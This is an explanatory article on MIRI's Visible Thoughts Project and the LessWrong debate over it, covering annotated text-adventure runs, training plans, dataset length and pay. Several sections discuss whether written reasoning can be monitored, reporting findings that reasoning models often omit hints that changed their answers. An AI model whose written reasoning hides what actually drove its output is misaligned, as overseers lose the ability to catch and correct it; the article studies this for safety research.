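# The LessWrong debate over MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project

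## What MIRI asked for and offered in November 2021

The Visible Thoughts Project aimed to collect stories with their authors' thinking written out beside the text, and to train a language model on them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, announced the project at the end of November 2021 and offered $1.2 million for the writing. It shut the project down in 2024.

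Most of the argument about the project took place on LessWrong, which its team describes as an online forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making, with a strong interest in making powerful AI systems safe. The site grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded MIRI, so the announcement reached a readership with close ties to MIRI.

MIRI wanted the stories in the form of a text adventure. In a role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a narrator called the dungeon master describes the world, the players decide what their characters do, and the dungeon master tells them what happens. In 2019 the programmer Nick Walton released AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model writes the narrator's part. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. AI Dungeon first ran on OpenAI's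 GPT-2, and from July 2020 also on its much larger successor, GPT-3. Players could type almost anything and get an answer. Reviewers of the early version liked that freedom, though one complained about the game's poor memory of earlier events.

MIRI was concerned that the game puts out story text "and we have no idea how". It wanted to test the hypothesis that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them more understandable, and perhaps also more capable, though greater capability was not the goal. Visible thoughts are reasoning that the model writes before its story text. The system's operators can read them, but the player cannot. MIRI insisted that the model actively use the thoughts to construct the story, so an explanation written afterwards would not qualify. If the model did use them this way, an operator could watch a plot twist develop, change a thought,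 and get a different story that still made sense.

### One step of a run

A complete annotated story was a "run", and a run consisted of steps. In each step the dungeon master thinks, shows the player a piece of story, receives the player's action and writes down its outcome. (MIRI's word for the piece of story is "prompt". In most writing about AI a prompt is an instruction to a model. Here it is what the player reads.)

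MIRI's sample story takes place at a magical academy under attack by zombies. It opens with thoughts in which the dungeon master records the main plot, notes that the quest will be of medium length, and lists what an opening has to do: give the player some backstory, tell them who they are, and introduce the first surprising sign of the attack. In the prompt that follows, it is the player's first day of classes. They arrived late the night before and missed the tour. They are following their roommate Lior to breakfast when they hear a shout in the distance.

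A few more thoughts follow, mostly details that the prompt has just established and that later text must not contradict, such as the roommate's name. The player then types an action, "What was that?" A one-line thought specifies that the question is for Lior. The outcome completes the step by restating the action as part of the story, with the player's character asking Lior the question.

In the thoughts for the following step, the dungeon master decides that the shout came from Morven, another first-year student, who has just discovered a zombie. Morven is an aggressive Fire mage and will try to burn it, out of everyone's sight. The dungeon master then works out that Lior recognises the voice and knows about the fire magic, but doesn't know there is a zombie. Lior is on good terms with the player's character and will say honestly what worries him, so in the prompt he remarks that it sounded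 like Morven and hopes that nobody is about to set the Academy on fire. The player sees only this remark about a reckless classmate, while anyone reading the thoughts also knows that Morven has a good reason to shout and that the author intended Lior's mistake.

Authors had to mark two kinds of thought differently. Reasoning inside the story's world, such as what Lior knows, went in plain text. Reasoning about the story as a story, such as the remark that the shout is there to introduce the opening premise, went in parentheses. MIRI called these Watsonian and Doylist, after Dr Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. In a later guide for authors, MIRI explained the difference by asking why the characters ran into a thief in an alley. Watson would answer that the thief was on his way back from the pub, while Doyle would answer that his characters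 were stuck and needed a clue, and that the story could use some action.

Square brackets mark facts to remember, such as names, lasting traits, and things the hero has picked up. The markings can overlap, so the note about the quest's medium length has both brackets and parentheses because it is a fact about the story that the author needs to remember. Optional curly braces mark moments when the dungeon master notices that the plot has no obvious way forward and has to back up.

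The thoughts did not have to contain everything. In an example from the guide, the dungeon master decides only that a magical creature will appear in a forest. The creature becomes a centaur in the prompt, and a thought after the prompt records that the forest has centaurs, in case the hero returns.

### Thirty million words

MIRI planned for each step to have about 250 words of thoughts, a prompt of about 50 words, and an action of 2 to 20 words. Each step would total roughly 300 words, most of which the player would never see. At about 1,000 steps, a run would come to 300,000 words, as long as several ordinary novels. MIRI estimated that this would take a skilled author two months of work. It required only that the story's world respond coherently to the characters, not that the fiction be publishable.

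MIRI planned to collect 10 runs first and then about 100. A hundred runs would total 30 million words. At two months each, they would take 200 author-months, or a little under 17 author-years, which MIRI put at 20. MIRI presented these figures as guesses. It said that it might begin with fewer or shorter runs, and that it did not know how much skill the writing would demand.

### The planned training

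MIRI intended to use the runs for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. A method that takes fewer resources leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the model some examples along with the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported good results with this method on many language tasks, typically using 10 to 100 examples, and left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work.

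The cheaper method works only if the examples fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token is about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is about five steps of a run. An entire run would need around 400,000 tokens, so even one complete example would not fit, whereas fine-tuning can work through a long text in pieces.

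Fine-tuning GPT-3 became much easier two weeks after MIRI's announcement, when OpenAI opened it to outside developers. *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (OpenAI, 2021) reported benefits from fewer than 100 examples, though for narrower tasks, such as sorting a freelancer's transactions for tax. MIRI had named GPT-3 and another large model, T5, as candidates for fine-tuning. MIRI thought it plausible that GPT-3 would be unable to use the dataset at all, in which case GPT-4 or a later system might manage.

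MIRI's first idea for the training was to give the model two modes. Write *h* for the recent history of the run, or as much of it as the model can take in, *t* for the next thought, and *p* for the next prompt. One mode receives the history and learns to predict the thought. The other receives the history together with that thought and learns to predict the prompt. Each mode learns by minimising its log loss:

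- thought mode: −log P(*t* | *h*)
- prompt mode: −log P(*p* | *h*, *t*)

P is the probability the model gives to the words the human author wrote. The loss is zero if P is 1, about 0.7 if P is one half (using natural logarithms), and about 4.6 if P is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the model gives higher probabilities to the authors' thoughts and prompts.

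During play, the thought mode would write a thought, the prompt mode would turn the history and that thought into story text, and the player would respond. All of this would be added to the history for the next round. An operator could edit the thought before the prompt mode used it. For example, the operator might replace the zombie with Morven spilling hot porridge. If the thoughts steer the story, the prompts that follow should be about the porridge.

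MIRI hoped that an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict what would happen next in the story, and occasionally answer questions about why something had happened. It also hoped that someone who disliked a development could edit the thoughts to change the story in a controllable way. MIRI set no numerical threshold for either result in the announcement, so it is unclear how accurate an observer's predictions would have to be to confirm the hypothesis.

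### The offer

MIRI would pay $20,000 for each of the first 10 runs it accepted. It offered another $1 million to whoever could scale the process up to a further 100 runs, or $10,000 a run. MIRI expected the winner to spend part of the million on producing the runs and keep the rest. It was prepared to release the money before all 100 existed, once someone had convinced it that their process would scale. It would also split the sum if several applicants showed similar ability at about the same time.

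The decision to accept or reject a run was "entirely and unilaterally" up to Yudkowsky or his delegates. The announcement promised a minimum quality bar and included a sample but didn't list criteria, and an author could in principle write 300,000 words and get nothing. Because of this risk, MIRI strongly recommended getting in touch before putting in much time. Applicants who wanted support had to describe an annotated run in their own words and write four short specimens with a commentary: two they thought good, one borderline and one bad. Promising applicants would get a 20-minute video call with senior research staff, and possibly regular check-ins, desk space in Berkeley and advances for hiring writers, which MIRI would deduct from any prize. MIRI reserved the right to adjust the terms in the first week, and revised them more than once in the years that followed.

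### Why MIRI wanted it

Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the announcement, gave two reasons for the project. One was to gather evidence about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Many proposals in the field assume that people will be able to read an AI's thoughts in some form, for instance to catch early signs of deception. Soares cited work by Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike. He did not "have much hope" in such plans, but he and Yudkowsky wanted to find out how far current systems could be made to work through steps that a person can read. A text adventure seemed a good place to try, because writing English paragraphs was among the things language models did best, and an introspective author can explain a fair amount of the reasoning behind a story's next paragraph.

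MIRI called its project less ambitious than Circuits, Olah's research programme, which tries to find out what happens inside a neural network by examining it directly. MIRI's model would remain a black box that happened to output readable intermediate text, and the project would not constrain how the model produced that text internally. Soares did not claim that people whose plans depend on readable thoughts would accept the experiment as a test of those plans, and he invited them to propose changes in the comments on LessWrong.

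The other reason for the prize was to find people who could run projects like this one. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that MIRI's limited capacity to carry out such projects held it back most, and an attempt to do the work privately earlier in 2021 had gone too slowly. Yudkowsky had a handful of further ideas that Soares thought worth pursuing, but they lacked people who could understand the point of such an idea, build a team around it and run it without constant correction. Soares wrote that MIRI would probably offer a job to anyone who turned out to be good at this.

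This second purpose partly explains the size of the order. An initial test of whether edited thoughts change a story would presumably need far fewer than 30 million words. But to find someone who could recruit and manage a pool of writers, MIRI needed a job big enough to require such a pool, and five-sixths of the money was for scaling up. Soares was modest about what this purpose might achieve, too. He knew of no plan for a good future with advanced AI that he thought had much hope, and he did not want to imply that small prize projects would save the world.

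The post drew a large response on LessWrong. A listing from about a year later shows it with a score of 242, which reflects readers' votes, and 104 comments. The same listing shows the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, with a score of 219 and 88 comments. The post drew less response on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. The copy there, *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* by So8res (2021), posted under Soares's username, reached a score of 35 and had two comments, both project updates from Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Soares had asked for suggestions on the LessWrong version, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

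## Would written thoughts show how a model reasons, or only make it more capable?

A model trained on MIRI's runs would write both thoughts and story text, but one LessWrong commenter doubted that the two would be related. The model might predict them "through unrelated mechanisms", in which case its thoughts would not show why the story went as it did. In MIRI's sample, for example, Lior worries about fire. A model might write a thought about Lior's honesty because authors often put such remarks in their thoughts, and then have him mention fire because characters at magical academies often do. The thought would seem to explain the line even though it hadn't helped produce it.

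The same commenter compared the project with Ought, an organisation that aimed to use machine learning to help people think. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and Paul Christiano, whose work Soares had cited. In both projects, an AI would predict the thoughts people have while solving a task. But Ought's proposals broke a problem into smaller ones and used the results. To find out whether a lorry fits under a bridge, such a system might first estimate the height of each and then compare them. A wrong height can produce a wrong verdict, so the commenter called the intermediate text "load-bearing". MIRI's plan seemed to involve only predicting the thoughts, with no check that they were relevant.

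Another commenter had seen researchers try to explain image-recognition networks by adding a second output, such as in a system that classifies medical images and also writes text about them. Such a system can make its diagnosis without using the text.

Another warning was that written thoughts could mislead readers. GPT-3 was poor at common sense and at reasoning about physical objects, yet it could write fluently about both. Someone who read a sensible thought about how a fire spreads might conclude that the model understood fire and mistake the explanation for a description of the model's internal calculations. That reader would be worse off than someone who had no thoughts to read and knew that the model was a black box.

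### What editing a thought can reveal

One reply was that the answer depends on whether the thought or the story text comes first. A thought written after the story text is a rationalisation of it, composed from the viewpoint of an imaginary dungeon master, whereas a thought written first is in the model's context when it generates the story. Most thoughts in MIRI's format come before the prompt, and MIRI later explained in its guide for authors that it wanted to capture the thinking that leads to the prompt. Another reply pointed to MIRI's plan to edit the thoughts and see whether the story changes.

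As before, let *h* be the history and *t* the thought, and let *x* be the prompt. MIRI's thought mode draws *t* from p(*t* | *h*), and its prompt mode draws *x* from q(*x* | *h*, *t*). If an operator replaces *t* with an edited thought *t′*, the prompt mode draws *x* from q(*x* | *h*, *t′*) instead.

If the prompt mode ignores thoughts, then q(*x* | *h*, *t*) = q(*x* | *h*, *t′*) for every pair of thoughts, and changing Morven's zombie to spilt porridge doesn't affect the probability of any prompt. The model picks its words partly at random, so a single changed story would prove little. The operator would have to generate, say, a hundred prompts from each thought and compare how often porridge appears.

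Training probably wouldn't produce a prompt mode that ignores the thoughts if they help predict what comes next. For example, the model might give the name Morven a 1% chance from the history alone, but a 50% chance after a thought that names Morven. The loss on that name would fall from about 4.6 to about 0.7, so training would favour a prompt mode that uses the thought. There is no such gain where the history already makes the next development obvious. Still, the objection in its simplest form looks weak against this design, and MIRI could have tested it with a small dataset.

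If editing *t* changes *x*, then *t* matters, but this test examines only q and doesn't show what produced *t*. One commenter asked whether having one model write the thoughts and another turn them into prompts would reveal anything about either model's internal state. A person could write the thoughts for the second model instead, so it's unclear what the first model adds apart from scale. The thought that Lior will speak honestly might come from an internal representation of his character, or from a tendency to write that sentence about roommates. If both give the same p(*t* | *h*), reading or editing the thought can't show which one produced it.

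One defender of the project wrote that the idea was to train the model so that its thoughts correspond to its internal calculations. But log loss rewards the model for matching the authors' words, regardless of how it computes them, and MIRI itself had left the model's internal workings unconstrained.

The editing test can also miss influences that the thought leaves out, because the prompt mode receives the history as well as the thought. Suppose the model makes a gatekeeper rude because the hero has a foreign name, but the thought says only that the gatekeeper is tired. If an operator changes "tired" to "cheerful" and the gatekeeper becomes more polite, the thought passes the test even though it never mentions the name's effect. To find that effect, the operator would have to keep the thought fixed and change the name in the history.

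One commenter accepted that the project would not give a true account of a network's inner workings, but still saw a safety benefit because safeguards that act on an AI's thoughts before they lead to action protect people better than safeguards on its actions alone. That works for whatever reasoning actually passes through the thoughts. Another commenter feared that tying the story to a thought would make the story simpler. Someone replied that a thought narrows what can follow without simplifying it. A model that has decided on a realist novel about fifteenth-century France can write something as complex as one that has decided on a surrealist space opera.

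### Were the authors' own thoughts genuine?

The model would learn its thoughts from people, whose explanations of themselves are not always reliable. Rationalisation, according to Cushman, in *Rationalization is rational*, happens when a person acts and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. An author who thinks of a good line and fills in the thoughts afterwards is doing much the same. One commenter worried that the dataset would consist of such thoughts, and suggested that one person write the thoughts and another the next piece of story, with no other communication between them. (The worry applied most obviously to a money-saving proposal to annotate existing books.)

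Yudkowsky had already done something close to this. Asked whether people could switch roles during a run, he explained that he and his co-author had written MIRI's sample in turns. He wrote an action, she wrote a thought and he wrote a prompt; then she wrote an action, he wrote a thought and she wrote a prompt. This meant that nobody wrote a prompt from their own thought. The benefit he mentioned was that they noticed immediately when a thought left too much open, because the other person had to write from it. Turn-taking also makes it hard to rationalise a prompt, since whoever writes the thought hasn't seen the prompt yet.

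Turn-taking can't fully ensure that written thoughts show how an author reasoned. *The limits of introspection*, a post written for LessWrong readers, quotes the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people reporting on their mental processes rely on implicit theories of cause and effect rather than true introspection. If so, an author can write down thoughts in the right order and in good faith and still be guessing. MIRI also didn't require turn-taking, and its later guide let one author write both the dungeon master and the player. Someone who had attempted a short run got the impression from the project's chat server that authors were recording their thoughts after the fact, although MIRI wanted them written beforehand.

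One commenter proposed a test of how much this mattered. Before releasing a run, MIRI would hide the run's thoughts and have another team invent replacements. Judges would then see both versions, and the second team would earn a reward for persuading them that its version was the original. If the judges did no better than chance, people could not tell an author's reasons from invented ones, and there would be little reason to expect them to do so with a model's.

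But a model trained on rationalised thoughts would not necessarily rationalise, because during play it would still write the thought first and the prompt mode would still read it. Thoughts composed with the finished prompt in view might even predict the prompt unusually well, which would teach the prompt mode to rely on them more. However, these thoughts would contain a tidy defence in place of the rejected ideas and real hesitations. That is a modest problem for the editing test, but a much more serious one for another kind of plan MIRI mentioned, in which developers would train an AI's thoughts against the thoughts of actual humans.

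### The capabilities concern and the private attempt

If written thoughts help produce a model's output, they may also make the model better at its task. Soares raised this problem in MIRI's announcement. He found it plausible that training on annotated runs would improve capabilities, at first in small ways such as a more coherent plot, better-maintained tension, and fewer contradictions about the state of the world. The method might then spread to other tasks, and he noted that it would have to spread beyond text adventures to help align much more advanced AI later on.

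MIRI considers powerful AI dangerous, so this was a reason for secrecy. Its policy was to try any such project privately before trying it in public, and to go ahead only if the benefit to alignment outweighed the likely gain in capabilities. It had therefore made a private attempt in mid-2021. Soares said MIRI dropped the secrecy because the private work was too slow, other people were already publishing related explorations and results, and he expected the capability gains to be fairly modest.

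Hardly any commenters pressed the concern about capabilities. A co-author of one of the explorations Soares had linked was enthusiastic about the idea and offered to have EleutherAI, a research group known for releasing its language models openly, help train MIRI's models for free. The commenter who linked a new paper on "scratchpads" listed "capability gain" among its results without further comment.

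That paper appeared at almost the same time as MIRI's announcement. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation before giving the answer. One task was to evaluate a polynomial such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1. A model got 31.8% right when fine-tuned to answer directly, and 50.7% when fine-tuned to write down the value of each term first. A LessWrong commenter had suggested that, before anybody paid for stories, MIRI's idea could be tested cheaply in a similar way, on simple mathematics such as long division, where a program can generate the explanations.

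Another commenter linked *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022), whose term for written intermediate reasoning, "chain of thought", became standard. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, in front of a question. Without any further training, this more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models on a set of school-level word problems. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than without it. This fits MIRI's guess that its project would need a model closer to GPT-3 than to GPT-2.

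Soares was right that written reasoning could improve capabilities, and on arithmetic the improvement was large. He was also right that others were developing the same idea anyway. Google's researchers needed only eight examples and none of MIRI's thirty million words, so continued secrecy seems unlikely to have protected anything.

Both papers also offer evidence on whether the written steps contribute to the answer. When Wei and colleagues tried examples in which the reasoning came after the answer instead of before it, performance was about the same as with no reasoning. The LessWrong commenter had drawn the same distinction, and here it measurably affected performance. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't help either, so room for extra computation was apparently not enough. Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further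 to answer without one. The earlier practice brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the steps help mainly while the model is writing them. A model that predicted its reasoning and its answers through unrelated mechanisms should not behave like this. But these tasks were calculations, where an answer depends on earlier results in a way that a line of dialogue may not, and Wei and colleagues said that fully explaining the computations behind an answer was still an open question.

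### How the doubts look now

Developers have since built models that routinely reason in writing before they answer, and the dispute has become a practical one about monitoring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that reading this reasoning for signs of bad intentions offers a real but fragile way to improve safety. On a hard enough task, a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so the important steps are likely to appear there. Further training could make them less likely to appear, and the paper urged developers to consider how their decisions affect how well this reasoning can be monitored.

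Working memory is a reason to expect some of the important steps to appear in the written thoughts, but not all of them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured the faithfulness of written reasoning, meaning how far it reflects what produced the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

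This is the gatekeeper problem from earlier. The hint is in *h* and changes *x*, but it is usually missing from *t*. An operator could edit the reasoning, see the answer change, and still not know about the hint. The warning about misled readers is therefore well supported, at least for influences a model can act on without working through them in writing.

These results don't directly test MIRI's hypothesis, because the models learned to reason in a different way. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a correct answer and leaves it largely free to choose how. (Nye and colleagues had proposed this in 2021 as the next step after scratchpads.) MIRI wanted to train a model to imitate thoughts that people had written down while making up a story. Its thoughts might stay easier to read, because no reward for correct answers would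 pull its reasoning away from the human examples. But it might equally learn to sound like a thoughtful author regardless of what determined the plot. Testing this would require training a model on the runs, editing its thoughts, and then changing details of the history to see which influences the thoughts leave out.

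## The first dispute over length, format and sources of text

Stella Biderman, the commenter who had offered EleutherAI's help with the training, thought the runs MIRI wanted were too long. She estimated that a single run would be about 600 pages. Someone else scaled up from MIRI's 30-page sample and got about 730. Either length was far more than the models of the time could process at once, and Biderman did not expect the best systems to make full use of such long texts even if the technology improved greatly over the next year or two.

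### What fits in the window

At about 400 tokens a step, GPT-3's 2,048-token window held only five steps of a 1,000-step run. MIRI planned to show the model only the most recent steps, which at step 500 would be roughly steps 495 to 499.

Suppose the hero finds a key at step 20, and the author notes it in square brackets because it will matter later. When the hero reaches the locked door at step 500, the author's thoughts mention the key, and the model is trained to predict those thoughts. But the note is now some 190,000 tokens back, far outside the model's context window. The model is therefore trained to mention a key that doesn't appear in its input, and enough examples like this might teach it to make up keys.

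The thoughts made the problem worse because they count as part of the history and take up about five-sixths of each step. Story text and actions alone come to around 60 words a step, so without the thoughts the same window would hold about 25 steps.

Biderman also argued for more variety. Language models tend to overfit when their training data is repetitive, learning the particulars of the examples instead of the general pattern. Ten runs cut to the size of the window would yield about 2,000 pieces from only ten fictional worlds. The same amount of writing in 100-step stories would yield as many pieces from a hundred worlds. Biderman expected short, varied scripts to train a much better model, provided each was at least as long as the window. She suggested asking for 100 scripts of 10 steps, or 10 scripts of 100 steps, instead of one long run. Even a 10-step script would fill GPT-3's window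 about twice.

### MIRI's case for long stories

MIRI replied that long stories are easier to write per step, just as novels are easier to write per page than short stories. An author with 1,000 steps can start from a premise such as zombies attacking a magical academy, improvise, and end up with a coherent quest. If the author improvised for only 100 steps, the text would probably stop just as the quest was getting started. To prevent that, the author would need a plot that gets somewhere interesting in 100 steps whatever the player does, which MIRI thought was much harder than improvising.

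MIRI also didn't want to build the limits of 2021 technology into the dataset. It expected later, "scarier" (more powerful) systems to be better at learning from 100 big examples instead of 10,000 small ones.

Biderman strongly disagreed about the writing. She cared about how many people could work at the same time, and thought it would be easier to find 1,000 people to write 60 pages each than 100 people to write 600 each. If someone gave up halfway, the project would also lose 30 pages instead of 300. She doubted the claim about scarier systems too. In her experience of training large models, the number of examples matters more than their length when the total amount of text is fixed. She also wanted a dataset that people could use for as long as possible, whereas MIRI's would not be useful until there were unrelated breakthroughs.

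The two views about writing are compatible, because each step may well be easier to write in the middle of a long story, and a thousand people writing short ones may still finish sooner. Dropouts seem a smaller problem than Biderman suggested, because 300 pages of an abandoned run are about as useful to a model that reads five steps at a time as 300 pages of a finished one. MIRI also later paid for partial runs.

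MIRI was right that the limit on length was temporary. In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context window of up to a million tokens, enough for two entire runs. But MIRI closed the project three months later, and short scripts would have been usable all along. Ten steps are too few to show the more coherent plots Soares hoped for over a whole run, but testing the effect of editing a thought requires only the thought and the prompt that follows it.

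MIRI gave way on length quite readily. It said it would be "happy, nay, ecstatic" to receive shorter runs that were complete and coherent, which would prove its worry about them wrong, and that it would pay for them in proportion to their length. Biderman took this to mean that ten runs of 100 steps could earn $20,000, and said this was the main thing she had hoped to achieve by commenting. She still had doubts about the experiment as a whole because, in her view, MIRI was calling it a pilot while planning a multi-year effort costing a million dollars. Someone else proposed that MIRI first request samples of at most 30,000 words, so that no one would spend too much time on work it might not use.

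### Starting with metadata

One commenter's team had already tried something related at almost no cost. They also wanted to be able to ask a language model what it was "actually thinking", and they chose metadata as the simplest way to begin. Metadata is information about a text, such as a book's title, a web page's address or the forum where a post appeared. Most large datasets already include it.

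The team inserted the metadata during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. A book's title might appear at random positions in the book, sometimes more than once, as an aside between an opening and a closing marker. The model therefore learned that an aside could appear at any point. Anyone who didn't want asides in the output could prevent the model from writing the opening marker.

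An operator could then write an aside to tell the model what sort of text to produce. The operator could also use an aside to estimate a passage's likely source, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to different labels between the markers. If it gave "New York Times" 10% and "4chan", an anonymous message board, 0.1%, it was treating the newspaper as a hundred times more likely. The team could combine the two uses by generating several continuations, discarding those whose labels fitted badly, and continuing from the rest.

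The commenter reported that this "sort of works". With larger models, the labels and the text were more informative about each other, and the labels helped to filter out some of the most irrelevant text. But the results weren't stunning, and the team prioritized other work. A label also contains much less than a thought, since it may identify a passage as journalism but doesn't explain the choice of the next sentence.

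Metadata has since found another use. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that having a model predict suitable metadata as an extra task can speed up pretraining, and that the more fine-grained kinds of metadata are the ones that help. This is closer to the capabilities gain Soares foresaw than to the understanding he wanted.

The commenter advised MIRI to start with something equally cheap. The model would then already know the format when better data arrived, and MIRI would have a clearer idea of which data was worth paying for. A few short examples should quickly show how much progress to expect, because the benefits of fine-tuning typically grow with something like the logarithm of the dataset's size. Write B(*n*) for the benefit from *n* runs, and suppose that B(*n*) = *a* + *b* log *n*. Then

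B(10) − B(1) = B(100) − B(10) = *b* log 10

Going from 10 runs to 100 would help as much as going from 1 to 10, but it would take 90 new runs instead of 9, which would cost $900,000 instead of $180,000 at the prices MIRI offered. If the rule held, MIRI could have estimated *b* from a few short runs and worked out roughly what the million dollars would buy.

Another commenter, who had fine-tuned GPT models on datasets of many sizes, agreed that a little data is enough for a model to seem to have learned a task, but said it can take several orders of magnitude more before extra data stops helping. The commenter had trained GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, on a collection of Tumblr posts roughly four times the size of MIRI's planned dataset, without reaching diminishing returns. The model still sometimes made mistakes about the site's slang or who was replying to whom. The commenter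 added that a half-trained model usually fails at random some of the time, so its quality is hard to judge at a glance. For MIRI, one successful edit to a thought would then be weak evidence of how the model would handle the next.

### Where else to get the thoughts

The commenter with the metadata also suggested paying people to add commentary to existing books. Someone pointed out that plenty of interactive fiction already had a suitable format, and that annotators could cover several branches of the same story. Another reader linked Laurent Bouzereau's annotated *Star Wars* screenplays as an example.

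Adding thoughts to finished text may not save any work. One person who had tried it found it "much more difficult" than having thoughts, writing them down and then writing the prompt that resulted. Most of the work was in the thoughts. By MIRI's own figures, a ready-made prompt saves about 50 words of writing in a step of 300. The other 250 become harder to write. This was one person's experience, but the people recommending the method did not report having tried it. Another commenter proposed asking fan fiction writers to annotate their own stories, which might avoid some of the difficulty because they could at least try to remember what they had been thinking.

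Several people wanted MIRI to go to companies that supply human-written data, such as Surge, Scale and Samasource, or to hire freelancers online. One of them thought the job should be "pretty easy" and was disappointed that so little had happened. Another was very excited about finding ways to collect large amounts of good data on strange, specific tasks, which seemed useful for alignment whatever became of this project, but was less convinced that annotating dungeons was useful. Someone replying to the metadata proposal similarly argued that the most valuable part of the project was probably learning to gather rich human data at scale, which was also part of Soares's purpose. On this view, using free metadata misses the purpose because the team would learn nothing about finding and managing writers.

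Other suggestions still relied on people, but had them speak their thoughts instead of writing them. One commenter proposed recording a dungeon master thinking aloud and having someone condense the transcript afterwards. The commenter argued that dungeon masters don't put the same effort into every action. They plan a good deal in advance, run many exchanges on autopilot and think hard at critical moments, and a form to fill in at every step might miss this. MIRI's format was less rigid than the objection implies, since 250 words was an average and MIRI had left one set of thoughts in its own example empty. But a recording would show where the dungeon master paused, which the commenter thought could help train a model to decide when to go on thinking and when to answer. Others proposed videos of people talking while playing a computer game, or chess games with the player's own explanations.

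One reader asked what models could learn from annotated dungeons that they couldn't learn from commented code. Programmers write comments in ordinary language to explain what their code is meant to do, and language models had already trained on a lot of it. The question is a good one because MIRI's editing test is easy to apply to code, by changing the comment above a piece of code and seeing whether the model writes different code. But comments are a poorer record of how the programmer reached the solution, because they usually describe it and leave out the rejected alternatives. Machine-generated mathematics, which was also proposed, would record the process better, since a program that solves a derivative step by step can print the steps it really took, in any quantity. However, those steps don't resemble what an author thinks while inventing a plot.

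### Why a dungeon?

Biderman would have preferred a more general request with no direct link to Dungeons & Dragons, because it was unclear how far lessons from this one would carry over. Another commenter, who had never played such games, found the dungeon theme slightly off-putting and suggested a blander setting, such as a play or an AI assistant. Someone else asked why MIRI didn't use fiction in general. Soares's reasons for the choice were that models wrote English well and that authors can explain their next paragraph, and both apply to most fiction. But a game adds a player whose actions the author can't fully plan for, so the author has to keep thinking throughout the story.

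The dungeon master's thoughts may also be a hard place to start. One commenter noted that a dungeon master has to simulate a world, shape a story, guess what the players want and write decent prose, all at the same time. The reasoning of a player who only wants to win would be easier to follow. Another commenter wanted the player's thoughts because an AI more intelligent than people would be acting in the real world, which is closer to the player's position than to the dungeon master's. This commenter suggested collecting both sets of thoughts together, since teams of two could share the work and MIRI would not have to pay for a second batch later.

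### Brackets and deliberate mistakes

The same commenter had tried writing a few steps and found the brackets a nuisance. They interrupted the writing, because the commenter had to decide whether each thought was a fact to remember, a remark about the story, or both. The commenter wondered whether MIRI would do better to drop the brackets, collect one and a half times as much text and let the model learn the differences. The brackets could still be worthwhile if researchers wanted to edit only one kind of thought, such as the facts in the story's long-term memory.

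A more serious objection concerned mistakes that MIRI had deliberately put into its longer sample. In several places the dungeon master writes the kind of nonsense that AI Dungeon often produced. The player answers with a special command, "Yo be real", and explains what was wrong. The commenter assumed that the mistakes were included to teach a model to accept correction. But a neural network learns whatever recurs in its training data, so it would learn the mistakes along with the corrections.

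MIRI's planned training would reward the model for matching the authors' words, including the bad ones. If one prompt in twenty is deliberate nonsense, a model that matches the data perfectly will write nonsense about one time in twenty. That would improve a model that already did so one time in five, but it would make a model worse if it wrote nonsense less than one time in twenty. MIRI wanted the dataset to remain useful for these better models.

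The commenter proposed that the dungeon master write good thoughts and a good prompt, and that the player then use the command anyway, without a reason the author would accept. The dungeon master would give in and try something else, even if the result seemed silly. A model trained on this would learn to defer to the player without learning to make the original mistakes, although it would also learn to abandon good ideas on request. MIRI could instead have kept the mistakes in the data and excluded them from the loss. The model would then read them as part of the history, but would be trained only to predict what the dungeon master wrote after the correction.

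## Pay, competition and changing terms until the 2024 closure

One commenter thought the pay for writing 300,000 words in MIRI's format was too low to attract skilled writers. The commenter calculated it at about 3.3 cents a word and said that most publications paid 6 to 10. The commenter also expected most skilled writers to prefer ordinary short fiction, because the work was so odd and would do so little for their careers.

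The 3.3 cents figure is correct for the larger part of the offer, $1 million for 100 runs totalling 30 million words. Authors could expect less than that on average, because MIRI intended the organiser to keep part of the million. If the organiser kept a fifth, 2.7 cents a word would be left for authors. The first ten runs paid $20,000 each for 300,000 words, or 6.7 cents a word, which is within the range the commenter gave for publications.

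A rate per word may make the work look worse paid than it was. About five-sixths of a run is thoughts, which MIRI hoped authors could, with practice, write in something like a stream of consciousness. That should be quicker than writing a magazine story, so it is fairer to compare pay by time. The table uses MIRI's estimates of 300 words a step and two months a run, and includes an offer from a reader, Ronny Fernandez.

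| Offer | Per step | Per word | Per author-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten runs | $20 | 6.7 cents | $10,000 |
| Next hundred runs, before the organiser's share | $10 | 3.3 cents | $5,000 |
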